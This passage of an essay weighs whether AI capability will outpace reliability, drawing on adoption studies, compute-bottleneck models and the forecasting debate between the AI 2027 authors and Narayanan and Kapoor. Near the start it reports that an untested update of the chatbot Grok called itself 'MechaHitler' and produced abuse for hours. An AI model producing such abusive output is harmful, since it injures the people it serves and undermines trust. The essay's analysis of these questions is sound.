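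The AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also describes how the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people went on using it.

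These examples show that people will adopt a capable system before anyone has shown that it is reliable. They are good evidence against the claim that adoption is slow, but they don't show that reliability arrived any sooner. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan can ignore a bad answer, while a passenger in a driverless car usually can't correct a bad turn.

Acceptance can also lag behind reliability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mention resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans." A city that bans safe self-driving cars delays their use for reasons other than reliability. The ban also reduces the cars' exposure to real driving, which slows progress toward the next nine of reliability.

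Some regulatory requirements can be met quickly. California requires at least 50,000 miles of driving for a phase of testing, which ten cars could cover in 50 days if each drove 100 miles a day. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about two hours. The state also requires a safety case, which could take much longer, but AI could help engineers assemble the evidence and regulators check it.

The fifth premise therefore combines two delays. One is the time people need to get evidence, which is part of the exposure problem. The other is the time they take to act on it, which can delay the benefits of a reliable system without making the system less reliable.

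### Capability work waits too

Even if all five premises held, the gap between capability and reliability would widen only if capability work involved less waiting than reliability work. AI researchers also wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast. That would mean 900 times as much mental work. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because finding better methods often requires trials that use a lot of it.

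*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* states this objection with a standard model from economics. In the model, output depends on physical capital K, here computing power, and labor L:

(w·K^ρ + (1-w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the speed-up from adding labor has a ceiling. With K = 1, L = s and ρ = -1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. With ρ = -0.5, thinking can partly replace experiments, perhaps because better researchers choose better experiments. If w is 0.7, ten times as much labor then gives a speed-up of 1.6, compared with 1.4 when ρ = -1, and the ceiling rises from 1.4 to 2.0.

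The same formula could describe reliability work, with miles driven in place of computing power. Thinking can replace some of those miles when a near miss reveals a fault before any crash, or when a proof makes some testing unnecessary. Nobody has measured ρ for this kind of work.

Some forecasters expect capability research to involve very little unavoidable waiting. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with 200,000 automated researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Its best guess is that such a company would progress about 20 times as fast, and at least roughly ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up requires waiting to take up at most 5% of the time now.

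The present evidence points to more waiting than that. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the estimate. With that overall speedup, w is 0.54 if AI has made the desk work ten times as fast, and 0.38 if it has made it three times as fast. Automated researchers might still reach 20 by changing what has to wait, for example by getting the same information from much smaller experiments.

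If capability work speeds up by a factor of 1.7 and reliability work by the illustrative 1.4, gains that each used to take 24 months would take 14 and 17.5 months respectively. The gap would grow, but much more slowly than if capability work involved no waiting. A laboratory with enough money can also shorten its wait by renting more computing power within weeks, but a car company that needs to test through a winter or a school year has to wait for it to pass.

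Capability work also has the advantage of automatic checks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research has many measures that a computer can score, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He expects progress on these measures to produce models that are better at almost everything. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the work is in defining measures that a system can't game.

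These measures are better suited to capability than reliability because they are averages. A test of 10,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of triggering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Fixing that failure would usually leave the score unchanged, so researchers who aim for higher scores have little reason to look for it. Rare failures need their own tests, and AI has so far been bad at designing those tests.

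Some capabilities are also hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with clear answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Part of the apparent lag in reliability may therefore be a general lag in everything that is hard to check.

### What the forecasters disagree about

The two camps wrote a joint statement for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that handling the long tail of errors is hard, and that AI could do a task well on average yet behave far worse than any human in the worst case. They thought it possible that AI would still be unfit for high-assurance settings in 2029. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought developers would plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan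 and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

Part of the statement soon became outdated. Both camps had expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be discovering new science independently. By November 2026, Patel was describing GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but not to do his video editor's job.

On November 10, 2026, both camps published new positions. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

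That forecast depends on the reliability lag being short. An AI system can't do nearly every job better than top experts if it occasionally makes mistakes they never would. But the biggest influence on the forecast was METR's report, which is much stronger evidence about capability than about rare failures.

Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization, STABL, to study bottlenecks. They now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will limit how fast society feels the effects. They also criticize people who point to a bottleneck without going on to ask how to make the slow step faster.

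Software engineering is Narayanan's main precedent. He says many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which nobody can specify precisely, and considers this bottleneck useful because it keeps people in control. The precedent is fair, but it comes from teams where people still did most of that work, and Kokotajlo's forecast is about what happens when people don't.

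Others fall between the two positions. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel there is about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI can extract many orders of magnitude more progress from a fixed supply of computing power and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) likewise argues that AI is improving AI research but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

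The disagreement is smaller for physical systems. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them. The essay *ai is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's overall view but accepts their points about the capability-reliability gap and slow adoption in safety-critical work.

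On reliability, the forecasters disagree mainly about whether much better AI could shorten the waiting itself. Better AI has clearly shortened it for software with automatic checks, and partly in driving simulators. For the next failure like Waymo's with school buses, Kokotajlo's view implies that AI would find all the causes before the cars met them and produce convincing evidence within weeks that the repairs worked, while on Narayanan and Kapoor's view most of the school year would still have to pass.
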